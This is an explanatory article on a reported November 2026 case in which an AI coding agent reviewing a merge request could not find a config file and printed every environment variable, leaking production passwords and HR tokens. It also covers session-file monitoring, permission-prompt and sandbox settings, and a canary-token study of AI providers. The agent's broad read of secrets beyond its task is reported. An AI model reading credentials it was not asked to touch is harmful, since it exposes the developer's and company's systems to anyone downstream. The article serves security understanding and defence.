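# The AI coding agent that leaked passwords after a configuration file went missing (reported November 2026)

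## What was reported, and how well is it established?

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'*, an article on the technology news site TechRadar, that an AI coding agent had leaked access tokens and live passwords during a routine code review. The leak happened when the agent could not find a configuration file and read far more of the computer's settings than the review required. The case came from AI Scout, a product that the network-security company NordLayer sells to employers who want to see how their staff use AI.

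A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software by reading files, running commands and editing code in repeated steps. The model only produces text. When that text requests an action, known as a tool call, the program carries it out and gives the model the result before its next step. The model's context window is everything it receives as input at a given step, including the output of earlier tool calls. A session is one continuous run, from the user's first instruction to the end of the conversation.

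Many developers run these agents on their own computers and under their own user accounts, so an agent can usually open whatever the developer can. That includes secrets, which are values that grant access, such as passwords, keys and tokens. Agents need some of this access. NVIDIA notes in its security guidance that they often can't work without platform tokens and API keys (strings that identify one program to another). A leak is a secret reaching any place not meant to hold it, whether that is a log on the same laptop or a public website.

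### The incident step by step

The agent had the routine job of reviewing merge requests. A programmer who has finished a change usually opens a merge request, which is a proposal to add the change to the main code after review (GitHub calls it a pull request). The reviewer reads the changed lines and the code around them, and often runs the program or its tests. An agent can do all of this. Most of the work is reading, and it seldom requires a password to a system that customers are using.

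According to the article's summary, the agent could not find "its config file". A configuration file holds a program's settings, such as addresses, options and sometimes passwords. Developers keep settings apart from code so that the same program can run against a practice database on a laptop and against the real one on a server. "Its" could refer to the program under review or to the agent, since coding agents have configuration files too. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a security firm's study of the traces that agents leave on a computer, describes one named settings.json in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program under review seems the better guess, because a reviewer who wants to run a program needs its settings, whereas an agent without its own settings file would probably just start with its defaults.

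According to the summary, the agent then "scraped the entire PC variables", which almost certainly means it read all of the computer's environment variables. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives to a running program. For example, a developer might set one named DATABASE_PASSWORD so that a program can log in to its database without the password appearing in the code. A single short command prints the name and value of every variable, but an agent that needed only one setting could have requested it by name.

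The values included live passwords, meaning ones that still worked. TechRadar's page title, as shown in browser tabs and search results, is more specific and mentions production passwords and HR tokens. Production systems are the ones that real customers or employees depend on, as opposed to the copies developers use for testing. A token is a secret string that a program presents in place of a username and password, so an HR token presumably gave access to some part of the company's personnel software. A production password in a log is more serious than a test password because anyone who reads it may be able to reach real data until the password is replaced.

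Afterwards the agent wrote "I leaked secrets", which the article quotes in its headline. Udinmwen presents this as a confession, but how far a model's account of its own conduct can be trusted is a separate question. According to the headline, other agents got around corporate protections.

### Variables, files and the ten sessions

TechRadar published the article under several titles, and the details differ between them. The summary for shared links mentions one review, one missing file and the computer's variables. The title for browser tabs describes an assistant "repeatedly reading entire configuration files across 10 sessions" and doesn't mention a missing file or a review.

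TechRadar's references to environment variables and to files could both describe a single read of one file. Developers commonly store environment variables in a small text file, usually named .env, which a program loads when it starts. An agent that opens this file and an agent that has the operating system print its variables can end up with the same passwords in the context window. SpecterOps found that Claude Code's configuration files can also define environment variables that contain API keys and cloud credentials. *Secrets in AI Generated Code*, a guide from Endor Labs, another security company, lists both local agent settings and configuration files for cloud infrastructure among the places where credentials turn up.

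But the agent more likely did both, on different occasions. An agent cannot read all of a file it cannot find, so "entire configuration files" must refer to files other than the missing one. The word "repeatedly" also suggests a habit, whereas a missing file would explain one lapse. TechRadar's wording doesn't rule out the simpler version, however. The question matters in practice because a rule that forbids an agent to open .env files doesn't stop it from running a command that prints the environment variables.

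It is less clear how the ten sessions relate to the leak. Runlayer's *Sessions*, the documentation of a different monitoring product, defines a session as one AI conversation or run. If NordLayer counts the same way, the ten sessions are separate conversations, perhaps on different days and perhaps with more than one developer. Reviewing one merge request would normally take one session. Read literally, the title attributes all ten to the assistant that admitted the leak. But "AI coding assistant" can mean a product or a single run of it, and an editor who had to fit an article into nineteen words may well have combined two findings that NordLayer reported separately.

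TechRadar's short description of the article also suggests that the ten sessions belong with this case. It reads "AI agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings", and a past warning would most naturally have come from an earlier session. The most coherent reading is that somebody told the agent in one session not to read whole configuration files, the agent did so again in later ones, and the missing-file incident happened in one of the ten. This is a reconstruction, however. Either way, the ten sessions can't be counted as ten leaks, because an agent can read an entire configuration file that contains no secret.

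### How AI Scout records an agent's work

Coding agents commonly store a record of each session, called the session file, on the user's computer, which lets the user return to an earlier conversation or resume it. AI Scout depends on this file.

NordLayer's product page *Shadow AI* explains the method. (Shadow AI is the industry's term for AI tools that employees use at work without the IT department's knowledge or approval.) For web chatbots, the employer installs an extension in the browsers it manages. The extension recognises ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek and HuggingChat. It records the user's prompts, the conversation transcript, the page's address and title, and what initiated the request. For attached files, it records only the name, type and size.

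For desktop programs and coding agents, the employer installs a second component, a desktop sensor. The sensor reads session files as the agent updates them, reconstructs the multi-turn conversation, and reports the tool, the user and any sensitive data it detects. It covers Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and eight other programs, and captures user prompts, the assistant's reasoning and tool calls.

NordLayer almost certainly detected the leaked passwords through the desktop sensor. A chatbot in a browser tab can't list a PC's environment variables, and the extension can't monitor programs outside the browser. If so, the agent was probably one of the eleven on the list, though NordLayer may have changed the list since.

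According to NordLayer, the sensor observes session files "without interrupting active work". The agent has usually already made a tool call by the time it appears in a session file. *AI Scout* (Foroudian, 2026), a short product description on the business site Dynamic Business, also lists stronger functions. AI Scout inspects prompts and uploads for credentials and other sensitive data before the employee submits them, and the employer can choose whether it warns, redacts or blocks. Those functions apply to what a person types or attaches. In the reported case, nobody appears to have typed a password. The agent fetched the passwords with a tool call, and the output went back to the model as a normal part of the work. TechRadar's headline and summaries do not indicate whether AI Scout raised an alert at that moment or somebody found the leak later in the records.

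Older safeguards would probably have missed this leak. Companies have long scanned code for secrets when a developer commits it (records a change in the project's history) or opens a merge request. GitGuardian (2026), a vendor of secret-scanning software, observes that secrets sent in a prompt or a tool call never reach these scans. It adds that most teams cannot tell which agents are running on their developers' machines or which of those agents access credentials. This second claim is a vendor's generalisation, given without figures, but the technical point about scanning is sound. For a leak like this one, the session file may be the only trace that the employer can read.

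### What a session file can prove

A session file is good evidence of what an agent did because the surrounding program records each tool call, including the exact text of a command that prints every environment variable. An investigator can follow the order of events without relying on anyone's memory or the model's description of itself: the user's instruction, the failed search for the configuration file, the broad read of environment variables, and the sentence "I leaked secrets". The instruction is particularly important because a developer who told the agent to print its environment would bear most of the responsibility for what followed, unlike one who asked only for a review.

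It is less clear how much of the file AI Scout keeps. NordLayer lists prompts, reasoning and tool calls, but a tool call, strictly speaking, is only the request. If the product discards the output, an investigator can see that the agent requested every variable but has to infer which values came back. Customers can also choose to keep less. Foroudian lists three retention settings: the full text, detections only, or categories only. A customer who keeps only categories would presumably have a record that a credential appeared, but none of the text. TechRadar printed a sentence from the agent, so somebody evidently kept the text.

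Session files can't establish other parts of the story, such as whether a password still works. To learn that, somebody has to try it or ask the system's owner. The label "production" could be based only on a variable name like PROD_DB_PASSWORD, or on the agent's own description of what it had read. TechRadar's wording implies that somebody checked, but it gives no hint of who did or how.

The file on the laptop also does not record how long the AI provider kept the secrets, who could see them there, or whether anyone ever used them. The reasoning in the file is weaker evidence than the tool calls, because the reasons a model writes down may not match what produced the action. The sensor covers only supported agents on machines where the employer has installed it. An agent that reviews merge requests on a company server leaves no session file on any developer's desktop, but the phrase "PC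 variables" suggests that this one was running locally.

### How far to trust the account

NordLayer has a commercial interest in the case, because a story in which a monitoring product catches an agent exposing production passwords is close to an ideal advertisement for that product. *AI security solutions for safer AI use*, another of NordLayer's sales pages, warns of security blind spots created by rapid AI adoption and offers access rules, filters and a company browser to address them. According to Foroudian, AI Scout costs $4 per user per month on an annual plan for up to 500 users, so a firm of 500 would pay $24,000 a year.

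TechRadar does not offer much of an independent check. Less than six weeks before the article on the leak, *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented AI Scout to the same readers and relayed NordLayer's warning that dozens of unsanctioned chatbots were widening every company's exposure to data leaks. In June the site ran a shopping piece, *NordLayer Summer Sale offers 20% discount across Lite, Core, and Premium plans* (Collins, 2026). Such coverage is not unusual in technology journalism and does not suggest that anybody made the case up, but it does mean that the article is best read as a second-hand version of NordLayer's account. The headline and summaries show no sign of confirmation from the affected company, the maker of the agent or an outside investigator.

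Selective reporting is a bigger worry than fabrication. NordLayer chose which sessions to describe, and readers can't tell how many it chose from. Its *Shadow AI* page has four statistics on AI at work, all from other companies, including a Cyberhaven Labs figure that 39.7% of the data entering AI tools is sensitive. None is a count of the agent sessions that AI Scout has monitored or of the leaks among them. A picture of the product's dashboard on the same page shows 3,481 findings, but it is illustrative, and the findings concern chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. One striking case is evidence that such leaks happen, but without a total it is almost no evidence of whether they happen in one session in ten or one in a million.

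NordLayer's evidence, however, came from a tool call recorded in a log. Readers have to take much less on trust than they would with a vendor's survey, which depends on the sample, the questions and the arithmetic. The behaviour is also technically unsurprising, since an agent that can run commands under a developer's account can print the environment in one step. It is therefore reasonable to believe the core of the report, that an agent failed to find a file, read far too much, and brought secrets into its session. The details that make the case alarming, "live", "production" and "HR", deserve somewhat less confidence, because NordLayer or its customer would have had to verify them outside the log.

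### What remains undisclosed

The headline and summaries omit most of the details an engineer would want, including the company's name. NordLayer could be describing a customer, a firm on a free trial, or its own developers. The difference matters because NordLayer would have needed a customer's agreement to publicise the leak, but not to write about itself.

They do not identify the agent or the model either. The list of supported programs narrows the possibilities only a little, because several of them let the user choose among models from different companies. Without both names, nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the model's choices, in the permissions the surrounding program granted by default, or in a setting the developer had changed. Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command, and it would help to know whether this one did and whether a person approved the command.

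The date of the leak is also not established, since November 2026 is only the month it was reported. The page title of Udinmwen's October article describes AI Scout as NordLayer's "new tool", so the leak plausibly happened in the second half of 2026. But the company may have been running the sensor with trial customers or on its own machines well before it told the press.

TechRadar does not mention an intruder, stolen data or misuse of the passwords in its headline or summaries. These also leave out how many passwords were exposed and whether they were rotated, meaning replaced with new ones and cancelled, which would have made the exposed values useless to anyone who had them. Where the passwords ended up is also missing. "Leaked" could fairly describe passwords that the agent posted in a merge request comment for the whole team to see, or passwords that went no further than the model's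 context window and the session file on the developer's own disk.

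## How can a missing file lead an agent to expose passwords?

The missing file led to a leak only because of what the agent did next and how much an operating system makes available to any program a developer starts.

### What an agent inherits from its user

An agent on a developer's laptop runs "with your filesystem permissions and your credentials", according to *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series by Docker, which sells sandboxes (restricted environments) for agents. The agent also receives the developer's environment variables.

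When one program starts another, the new program normally receives a copy of the first one's environment variables. A developer opens a terminal, which loads the variables from the developer's profile. The agent starts from that terminal and gets a copy, and so does each command the agent runs. A command can therefore receive the database password without anyone deciding that it needs it.

The variables also usually belong to the user, not to a project. If a developer stores a token in a profile to test HR software, it will still be there months later when an agent reviews unrelated code. This is probably the simplest explanation of how a code review could expose an HR token.

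Makers of agents can't switch inheritance off entirely, because commands need some variables to find other programs. Bernstein, a tool that launches coding agents, gives each agent only the variables it needs. According to Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, every agent would otherwise inherit database addresses, the tokens of automated build systems and every API key the operator had loaded.

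Whatever a command prints then enters the context window. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a scanner examines file contents, web pages and command output before they enter the context. The scanner looks for prompt injection, which is text that an attacker has planted to give the model instructions. A line containing a working password would presumably pass, because it gives no instructions.

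### A reconstruction with invented values

This example is a reconstruction. All its names and values are invented, and the real case may have differed in any detail.

A developer named Dana, working on a Linux laptop, asks an agent to review a merge request. The change affects a small program that sends test results to a company server, and the agent tries to run the program. It needs to read the server's address from a settings file. Like many teams, Dana's team keeps that file out of the shared code. Dana's copy of the project doesn't have one, so the program stops with an error.

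The agent now needs one value, the server's address. Many programs accept the same setting from either a file or an environment variable, so the environment is a sensible place to look. The agent runs `env`, which prints every variable:

```
PATH=/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin
HOME=/home/dana
USER=dana
SHELL=/bin/bash
LANG=en_GB.UTF-8
EDITOR=vim
TMPDIR=/tmp
APP_MODE=development
APP_PORT=8080
REVIEW_SERVER=build-07
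PROD_DB_PASSWORD=heron-41-lattice
HR_API_TOKEN=invented-7qk2
```

The agent needed one value but read twelve. Of the other eleven, nine were harmless and two were the production database password and a token for the HR system, neither of which was relevant to the review. A real developer's machine often has several dozen variables, so the share of unneeded values would usually be higher.

The agent then supplies the address, runs the program and finishes the review. Dana sees a completed task, but both secrets are now in the context window. If Dana had kept the same twelve lines in a .env file, opening it would have exposed them too.

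### Narrower ways to look

The agent had at least three other options. The table compares them with what it did, using Dana's twelve variables.

| Action | What enters the context window | Secrets exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List every variable with its value | 12 names and 12 values | 2 |
| Check whether REVIEW_SERVER exists | Yes or no | 0 |
| List the names without the values | 12 names | 0 |
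| Stop and ask Dana | Dana's answer | 0, unless Dana pastes one |

The commands in the first three rows all run with the same access, and each receives a copy of all twelve variables, including the password. They differ only in what they print, which is all the model receives.

The agent needs a variable's name to check for it. The name is easy to find in a code review, because the agent is already reading the program's source code, which normally contains the name of every variable the program looks for. Once the check succeeds, a second command can print that variable's value alone, so the agent reads only the value it needs.

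Listing only the variable names works even when the agent doesn't know what to look for. The names reveal that Dana has access to a production database and an HR system, which might interest an attacker, but they don't give access to either. However, a common shortcut for listing names can also expose parts of the values. It prints each line of the environment up to the equals sign. If a value runs over several lines, as a private key often does, most of its later lines have no equals sign, so the shortcut prints them in full. Some shells have a built-in command that prints only the names.

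A filtered search of the environment may or may not expose a password, depending on the search term. If the agent searches for "review", it gets one line. If it searches for "URL" or "database" to find an address, it may also get a password, because many programs take a database's address, username and password as a single value. Anthropic uses such a value, named DATABASE_URL, as an example in its instructions for hiding only part of a variable from Claude Code's commands.

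Asking Dana exposes nothing by itself, and Dana might reply that the review doesn't require running the program at all. But asking interrupts Dana, and it doesn't work if nobody is watching the session. Dana could also reply by pasting the whole settings file, which would expose the passwords just as `env` does. Printing everything with `env` avoids these obstacles to finishing the task. It takes one command, requires no guessing and nearly always works, which is some reason to expect it from an agent that tends to finish what it started.

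### Why the model does not separate a password from a setting

The order of events explains most of the leak. The model writes the command `env`, which contains no password, before there is any output. The surrounding program then returns the whole output at once, so the model cannot skip a line that contains a password. Current models can almost certainly recognise PROD_DB_PASSWORD as a secret, but only once the line is in the context window, along with the password itself. The sentence "I leaked secrets", which Udinmwen quotes, is consistent with an agent that recognised the passwords only after reading them.

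An operating system stores each environment variable as a name and a piece of text, with no label to mark sensitive values. The name may not reveal a password either, because developers follow only loose naming conventions and could store one in a variable called LEGACY_LOGIN. Settings files have the same problem, and may have a port number on one line and a password on the next.

The model could have predicted that printing the environment on a developer's machine was likely to print secrets. Experienced engineers know this, and a model trained on large amounts of programming advice has presumably seen the warning many times. The mistake was therefore in the choice of command, and the model had no good options left once the output arrived.

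Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested for this kind of foresight in a joint evaluation of agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding and web navigation, with no focus on attacks. They divided the risk of leaking data into five categories. One is a lack of data awareness, with passwords as the example, and another concerns awareness of the audience, such as whether recipients are inside or outside the organisation. An agent might know that a string is a password and still post it where colleagues can read it. In Dana's case, the first failure is a lack of data awareness, and it happens before the agent has written anything for anyone.

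### Settings files that load automatically

Coding agents load their own settings files at startup, without the model deciding to. Two of the eleven agents on NordLayer's list, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have detailed public documentation on this. The other nine may work differently.

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code reads the variables in a settings.json file however the developer launched the program, and they override any terminal variables of the same name. A settings file can apply to one developer in every project, to one developer in a single project, or to everybody on a project, in which case it is stored with the shared code. An administrator can also deploy settings to a whole organisation. By default, the agent's commands inherit any password in these files. Dana could therefore have secrets in the environment without setting a variable in the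 terminal, perhaps because a colleague added one to the project's file.

Codex reads a file named config.toml from the user's home folder. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it also looks for such files in every folder from the top of the project down to the one where the user is working, and uses the nearest one if two conflict. Codex loads a project's files only if the user has marked the project as trusted. These files can contain secrets. One example in OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives an API key to a helper program that connects Codex to another service.

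When Claude Code loads a password from settings.json, the password goes into the program's memory and reaches the model only if a command prints it or the agent opens the file. Written instructions can go to the model directly. At the start of a session, Codex puts the text of a project file named AGENTS.md into the model's input, up to 32,768 bytes by default. A password carelessly included there would enter the model's input without a tool call.

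A project's .env file is separate from the agent's own settings, but the agent can open it like any other file. Anthropic and OpenAI both use .env files in their documentation as an example of files a user might want to block.

If TechRadar meant the agent's own file by "its config file", any variables that file supplied would have been missing too. A command that depended on one of them would have failed, and the agent would have faced the same search as in Dana's case.

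### When the agent has to ask

Whether Dana could have stopped the broad read depends on the agent and its settings. According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code's standard mode requires approval to run a command or edit a file, but not to read one. Many commands that only read are also exempt. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation lists more than a dozen that run without a prompt, including `cat`, which prints a file, and `grep`, which searches one. An agent in the project folder could therefore print Dana's .env file without asking.

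Anthropic does not name `env` among the commands that run without approval, so printing the environment would probably bring up a prompt. Anthropic has clearly considered this risk for at least one command, `ps`, which lists running programs. It normally needs no approval, but Claude Code asks first if the options could make it print environment variables. An agent can therefore reach the same twelve values by two routes, and by default it has to ask about only one of them.

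The prompt is also a weaker check than it sounds. A user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code then saves the approval for future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. If Dana had once given that answer for `env`, the agent could have printed the environment in later sessions without asking again. In auto mode, a separate model reviews commands in place of the user.

Claude Code's sandbox can also remove the permission prompt. It is off by default and has an option to run sandboxed commands without asking. Those commands still inherit all environment variables unless the user has specified which ones to hide. A developer who turned on the sandbox for safety and chose that option would probably no longer be asked before `env` printed both secrets.

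Even when an approval prompt appears, it shows only the command, because the output doesn't exist yet. The person approving the command therefore has much the same difficulty as the model in foreseeing what it will reveal. On seeing a three-letter command, Dana would have to remember that a profile file still contains an HR token from last spring.

Codex relies less on asking the user for approval. By default, as of May 2026, the model decides when to ask, and commands run in a sandbox that prevents them from changing files. The sandbox doesn't stop commands from printing environment variables, since printing changes no files. Codex does filter the variables before running a command, passing on all of the user's variables except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in the name. Claude Code has a broader option that strips credentials from commands, but the user has to turn it on.

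With Dana's variables, the Codex filter would remove HR_API_TOKEN but let PROD_DB_PASSWORD through. The agent would see eleven lines, including one secret. The filter checks only names, so it would also remove a harmless variable named KEYBOARD_LAYOUT. A program that needs a removed token will fail without it, which gives the agent another missing value to look for.

TechRadar's page title mentions HR tokens as well as production passwords. If Codex had listed the environment with its default filter, it would probably have left out the tokens, assuming their variables had ordinary names. This weakly suggests that the agent in the real case was not Codex, had different settings, or found the tokens in a file, which the filter doesn't cover. The evidence is much too thin to show which.

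### No attacker is needed

Writers on coding-agent security tend to assume that somebody is trying to trick the agent. Microsoft's analysis of agents that review pull requests on build servers concentrates on untrusted text in the title, description or comments, which reaches a model that can also access secrets and a command line. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) mentions a flaw that let an attacker use specially written settings to collect GitHub tokens from environment variables. Anthropic presents its option for stripping credentials as a defence against planted instructions.

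Nothing of the kind happens in Dana's case. The merge request is legitimate, the error message is accurate, and Dana asked for an ordinary review. In *AI Insider Threat*, published by GitGuardian, McDaniel (2026) argues that agents now fit the definitions of insider threat used by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the standards body NIST and the security centre CERT. Those definitions depend on access, not intent. The point holds even without the vendor's sales pitch, because an agent with Dana's access can expose Dana's passwords while trying to do exactly what Dana asked.

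Roleke's experiment, described on a personal blog, comes close to testing this directly. Roleke planted realistic secrets in the usual places in six software projects and had coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, work on them. A program between the agents and the AI providers logged every outgoing message. One prompt asked the agent only to look around the code and help with configuration and setup. On every run, every agent sent at least one planted secret from each project to its provider. The number varied, and in one project, Canvas, agents sent an average of one secret although several were available.

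Roleke acknowledges that that prompt practically invited the agents to open configuration files, so the result doesn't show how often code reviews lead to leaks. But a missing settings file can turn a review into a similar task, because an agent that decides to run the program has to configure it first.

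## Where do the secrets go, and when is it a breach?

After the agent runs `env`, Dana's production database password is in the context window. Nobody can open a context window directly, but the agent's program saves its text on the laptop and sends it to the company that runs the model. The agent can also copy the password into anything it writes afterwards.

| Place | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Can Dana's company delete it? | Did the reported passwords get there? |
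| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider's servers | The provider's systems and perhaps some staff | Days to years, depending on the contract | Only through the provider | Almost certainly |
| Session file | Anyone or any program with access to Dana's account | Weeks or longer | Yes, except in backups | Almost certainly |
| Monitoring product | The employer's administrators, perhaps the vendor | Depends on the employer's settings | Probably | Unclear |
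| Merge request comment | Everyone who can see the project | Until somebody deletes it | Yes, but not emails already sent | Unknown |
| Build log | Usually everyone who can see the project | Often 90 days | Yes | Unknown, but less likely |
| Commit | Everyone with a copy of the project | Indefinitely | Only from copies it controls | Unknown |

The headline and summaries of Udinmwen's article do not include a destination for the secrets, so the last column is inference. A cloud model has to receive a command's output before it can continue, and NordLayer's sensor works by reading session files. Whether the secrets reached the other places depends on what the agent wrote and how the employer had set up its tools.

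### The model provider

Unless Dana's company runs the model on its own hardware, the password leaves the laptop at the agent's next step. The model retains nothing between steps, so the program sends the whole conversation so far each time. If the agent reads the password at step 5 of a 30-step session, the program will normally send the password to the provider 25 times. If Dana resumes the session a week later, the program sends the password again.

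The provider's automated systems process every request, and people may read some of the requests. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, using leaked internal documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. That report concerns ChatGPT, and a business contract for a coding agent may well prohibit this practice.

The contract also determines how long the provider keeps the password. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumer users' chats and coding sessions for five years if they allowed training on them, and for 30 days if they didn't. Business accounts had separate terms. OpenAI's API documentation that year gave 30 days as the usual limit for keeping logs used to detect abuse. Both companies revise these terms, so Dana's employer would have to check those that applied to Dana's account on the day of the leak. If a developer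 uses a personal subscription for company work, the password could be stored for five years instead of a month.

Some customers can get zero data retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the privacy site anoni.net, defines this as the provider not routinely storing prompts and responses after it processes a request. The provider still receives the password and must hold it in memory while the model runs.

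Deleting the conversation from the chat history doesn't guarantee that the secrets are gone either. The developer cyclopt_dimitrisk points out in *Your secrets don't need a git commit to leak* that the user can't know what the service logged, cached or forwarded before the deletion. Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

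### The laptop and the monitoring product

The session file usually contains the password in plain text. In 2025 Claude Code deleted these files after 30 days by default, though the user could change the period. Until the file is deleted, any program Dana runs can open it. That includes another coding agent, so a password from one session can end up in the context window of the next. Backup software may also copy the file to a company server and keep it for years.

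Thieves already look for files that agents create. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a network of decoy web servers with fake `.env` files. One thief asked the servers for `.env` files and for the settings files of the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Aider. Dana's session file would not be on a web server, but malicious software on a laptop could search for a similar list of files.

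AI Scout's sensor may create another copy of the password. If the employer keeps the full text of sessions, the product that detects the leak also stores the password where administrators who never had access to the production database can read it. If the employer keeps only categories, the password probably goes no further than the laptop and the provider. In the reported case, whoever quoted the agent had probably read part of the session, though nothing suggests they passed on the passwords.

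### Comments, build logs and commits

An agent that reviews a merge request normally posts its findings as a comment. Dana's password would appear in that comment if the agent pasted the output of `env` to show why the program had failed to start. On GitHub, anyone who can read the project can read the comment, and anyone can read a public project. If someone edits the password out of the comment, it stays in the edit history until somebody removes it there too. GitHub also emails new comments to people who follow the merge request, and nobody can recall those emails.

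A build log is the output of the server that compiles and tests each proposed change. The password could get into the log if the agent ran on that server, or if it added a line to a test that printed the password. GitHub replaces secrets it recognizes with asterisks in its build logs, but it might not recognize a password from Dana's laptop. GitHub keeps these logs for 90 days by default. The reported agent probably ran on somebody's own computer, so a build log is the less likely destination.

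A leaked password lasts longest in a commit, because every copy of a project normally contains its whole history. Removing the password in a later commit leaves it in the earlier one. The company can rewrite the history on its own server, but not on the laptop of a contractor who downloaded the project last month. Session records can also end up in commits. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that this has happened with chat transcripts in public repositories.

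*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, relays an account by Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, of a leak in the summer of 2026. A coding agent working on a public GitHub project committed an access token for a private data store. Somebody used the token to download samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days between 24 June and 14 July, and searched them for credentials. One agent's mistake at Together therefore exposed secrets that other companies' staff and agents had sent there. Retention also matters, because nobody could have downloaded prompts that Together had not kept.

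### Two million prompts with decoy secrets

A password can also pass through companies Dana has never heard of. Many AI applications send their requests to a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many companies that host models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that prompts travel encrypted, but each company along the way decrypts them to decide where to send them next.

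The security company Dragos tested what happens on these routes from July to November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos put canary tokens in two million prompts. A canary token is a decoy secret that alerts its owner when somebody uses it. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the decoys included unique web addresses, passwords for logging in to remote computers, and genuine keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each decoy went into a single request, so Dragos could trace any use of it to a specific prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

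Dragos also mapped the routes. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly broken requests, because each router wraps the next company's error message in its own, and the nested messages show the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found a system it couldn't identify on several hundred of them.

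The worst results came from companies that host models. Attackers had broken into at least three, the earliest in mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took about 200 AWS keys, every key Dragos had sent to that company during a few short periods in late October. Some came from requests the company had rejected before any model ran. Dragos therefore believes the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, in which case no rule about storage could have protected the keys. At the other two companies, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention.

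The attackers tested some of the keys within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They listed stored files, searched for more secrets and tried to create their own user accounts. Faisal mentions a key that Dragos sent on 21 October. Somebody first used it the next day and was still using it three weeks later.

Other secrets leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request, sellers turned on logging and read the requests they received. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried each by hand on Dragos's test server. The published accounts don't include a total for such sellers. McDaniel (2026) adds in *Dragos Canary Study* that one router was sending traffic to a marketplace without disclosing it, and that a customer's privacy setting applies only to the first company on the route.

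Dragos also found that, from July to October, an unnamed Chinese AI lab visited the secret web addresses in over half of the test prompts that reached its models. For requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention, the share was about two thirds. One address appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the address, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

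Automated security monitoring may explain part of this kind of traffic. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, summarises a statement of 24 November by the Chinese AI company MiniMax. MiniMax admitted that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for zero data retention, and had automatically visited some of those addresses. It stopped doing this on the routes it had confirmed. Apart from those visits, it found no disclosure of prompts to outsiders in the requests it checked. An automatic visit to a link is less alarming than an attempt to log in, but for zero-retention requests it still means the address went into a log the customer had asked the provider not to keep.

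On 22 November OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which offers one model from one provider. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) notes that some of the label withdrawals were precautionary, so not all 125 are confirmed failures. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named its three providers or said whether they are the same three.

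### What the decoys could not detect about large providers

The experiment only partly answers whether the same thing happens when a coding agent connects directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. According to Cornelißen, one large US provider fetched a secret address more than two months after a single request to its search service. The provider had evidently kept the address somewhere, but the fetch doesn't show that a person read the prompt or that anyone stole it. None of the published accounts describes a theft of keys from a large US provider.

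That silence is some evidence that nobody was stealing requests in bulk from the large providers. Attackers who steal AWS keys generally try them, often within hours, so a thief copying every request at a large provider for months would probably have set off an alarm if Dragos was sending keys there. The strength of this evidence depends on how many keys Dragos sent to each provider, and the accounts give only the overall total.

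A decoy also reveals a leak only if someone uses it. No alarm goes off if a provider stores prompts for 30 days and a reviewer reads some of them, or if a spy who wants source code ignores the keys. The two million prompts don't give a leak rate for ordinary users either, because Dragos chose its routes in order to test them, and some were much riskier than others.

Whether any of this applies to the agent in the November report depends on how it connected to its model. The findings about routers and marketplaces matter little if it connected directly to a large provider, but they are highly relevant if the developer chose a cheap model through a router, as several of the agents that AI Scout monitors allow.

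The danger also depends on the kind of secret. An AWS key works from anywhere, but Dana's database password is useful only to somebody who knows the database's address and can reach it over the network. `env` didn't print the address, and many companies don't let outside computers connect to their databases. An HR token for an online service would more often work from anywhere, so it is the more dangerous of Dana's two secrets in a stranger's hands.

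### When a leak becomes a personal data breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to," such data. The breach can be accidental or unlawful, so an agent's mistake can qualify. But it must affect personal data, which means information relating to an identifiable person. A leaked password for a database of test results is a security failure and may be an expensive one, but it isn't a personal data breach if neither the password nor the database relates to such a person.

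A leaked HR token is harder to classify as a breach or not, because it gives access to a system that holds personal data but contains none of the records itself. TechRadar's page title mentions "HR tokens" but no records, so the public account describes exposed access. Whether anyone's records were exposed depends on who used the token.

If only the company used the token before it stopped working, the employees' records stayed where they were. A lawyer might still argue that a token issued to Dana by name is personal data about Dana, but a cancelled token poses hardly any risk. If a stranger used the token to open employees' files, that is unauthorised access and clearly a breach.

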